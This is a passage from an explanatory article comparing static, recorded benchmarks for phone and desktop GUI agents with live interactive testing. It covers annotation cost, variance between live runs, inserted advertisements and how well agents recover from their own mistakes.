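This method would be hard to combine with MobiBench's. If an agent opened the category menu and then saw the results of a search for "blue kettle", its history would not match the screen. MobiBench avoids this mismatch by rewriting the history, and Semi-Online Performance does so by rejecting the choice to open the menu. A graph can keep both the agent's history and its choice of route if someone has recorded the next screen.

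### What static and interactive tests cost

All three methods are appealing because nobody has to write a program to check each task. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code in 92 files behind AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 lines per task. Writing that code requires knowing how each app stores its data. Running an agent live also took about five times as long as testing it on recordings.

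Much of the work of recording tests is going through the app page by page. MobiBench's version of the AndroidWorld tasks required 991 pages. Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid route would have taken about 6,533, or 6.6 times as many. The number of routes multiplies with each choice, so three valid actions at each of five steps make 243 possible sequences.

These figures don't include all the work for either benchmark. MobiBench's annotators also had to review the possible actions on every screen. AndroidWorld's code can produce new versions of a task indefinitely, while the details of a recorded task, such as the date or contact, stay fixed.

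Recording demonstrations can be cheap. For *OpenCUA*, annotators demonstrated about ten desktop tasks an hour, and the collection of more than 22,000 tasks cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task. AgentNetBench's 100 tasks come from this collection, though adding the alternative answers took more work.

Static tests also avoid the variation between live runs. *OpenCUA* reports running one model on OSWorld 16 times, set to always choose its most likely output. The model completed about 20% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs. Small differences, such as the date on the computer, could lead it to act differently. Recordings let developers test a change to an agent without this noise, but they can't show how well the agent copes with similar differences between users' computers.

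### Screens and mistakes that nobody recorded

A static benchmark can include interruptions if its designers expect them. One part of *Mobile-Bench-v2* uses 2,504 existing phone recordings with advertisements inserted. Qwen2-VL-7B handled 17.4% of these interruptions correctly, and OS-Atlas-7B handled 21.7%. After training on recordings with inserted advertisements, both models handled at least 96%.

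Such a high score shows that the models had learned to deal with this kind of advertisement, but not that they could handle an unfamiliar one. Some difficulties in live apps also depend on timing, whereas a saved screenshot stays the same however long the agent takes. The researchers describe advertisements that vanish after a countdown, so that a slow agent taps whatever is underneath. Others can't be closed at first, or open another app if the agent taps in the wrong place.

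Recovery from mistakes is just as hard to record. MobiBench fails an agent at its first wrong action, so checking its work can help only if the agent catches the mistake before acting. When Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review each proposed action before taking it, the model's success rate fell from 42.7% to 38.2%. The review corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 correct ones with wrong ones.

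ColorBench lets agents recover from some mistakes because its graph includes wrong actions and ways to return from them. On this benchmark, a module that reviewed the agent's work raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success rate from 17.1% to 25.1% and GUI-OWL-32B's from 28.6% to 31.4%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the MobiBench experiment because the models and modules differ, but an agent has more to gain from noticing a mistake when it can still go back.

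ColorBench's graph includes mistakes that models made when Song and colleagues tested them on its tasks. An agent that opens the same wrong page as one of those models can go back and continue. If an agent makes a new kind of mistake, the graph may have no screen to show it. That agent could then score lower than one whose mistakes are already in the graph, even if both are equally good at correcting mistakes.
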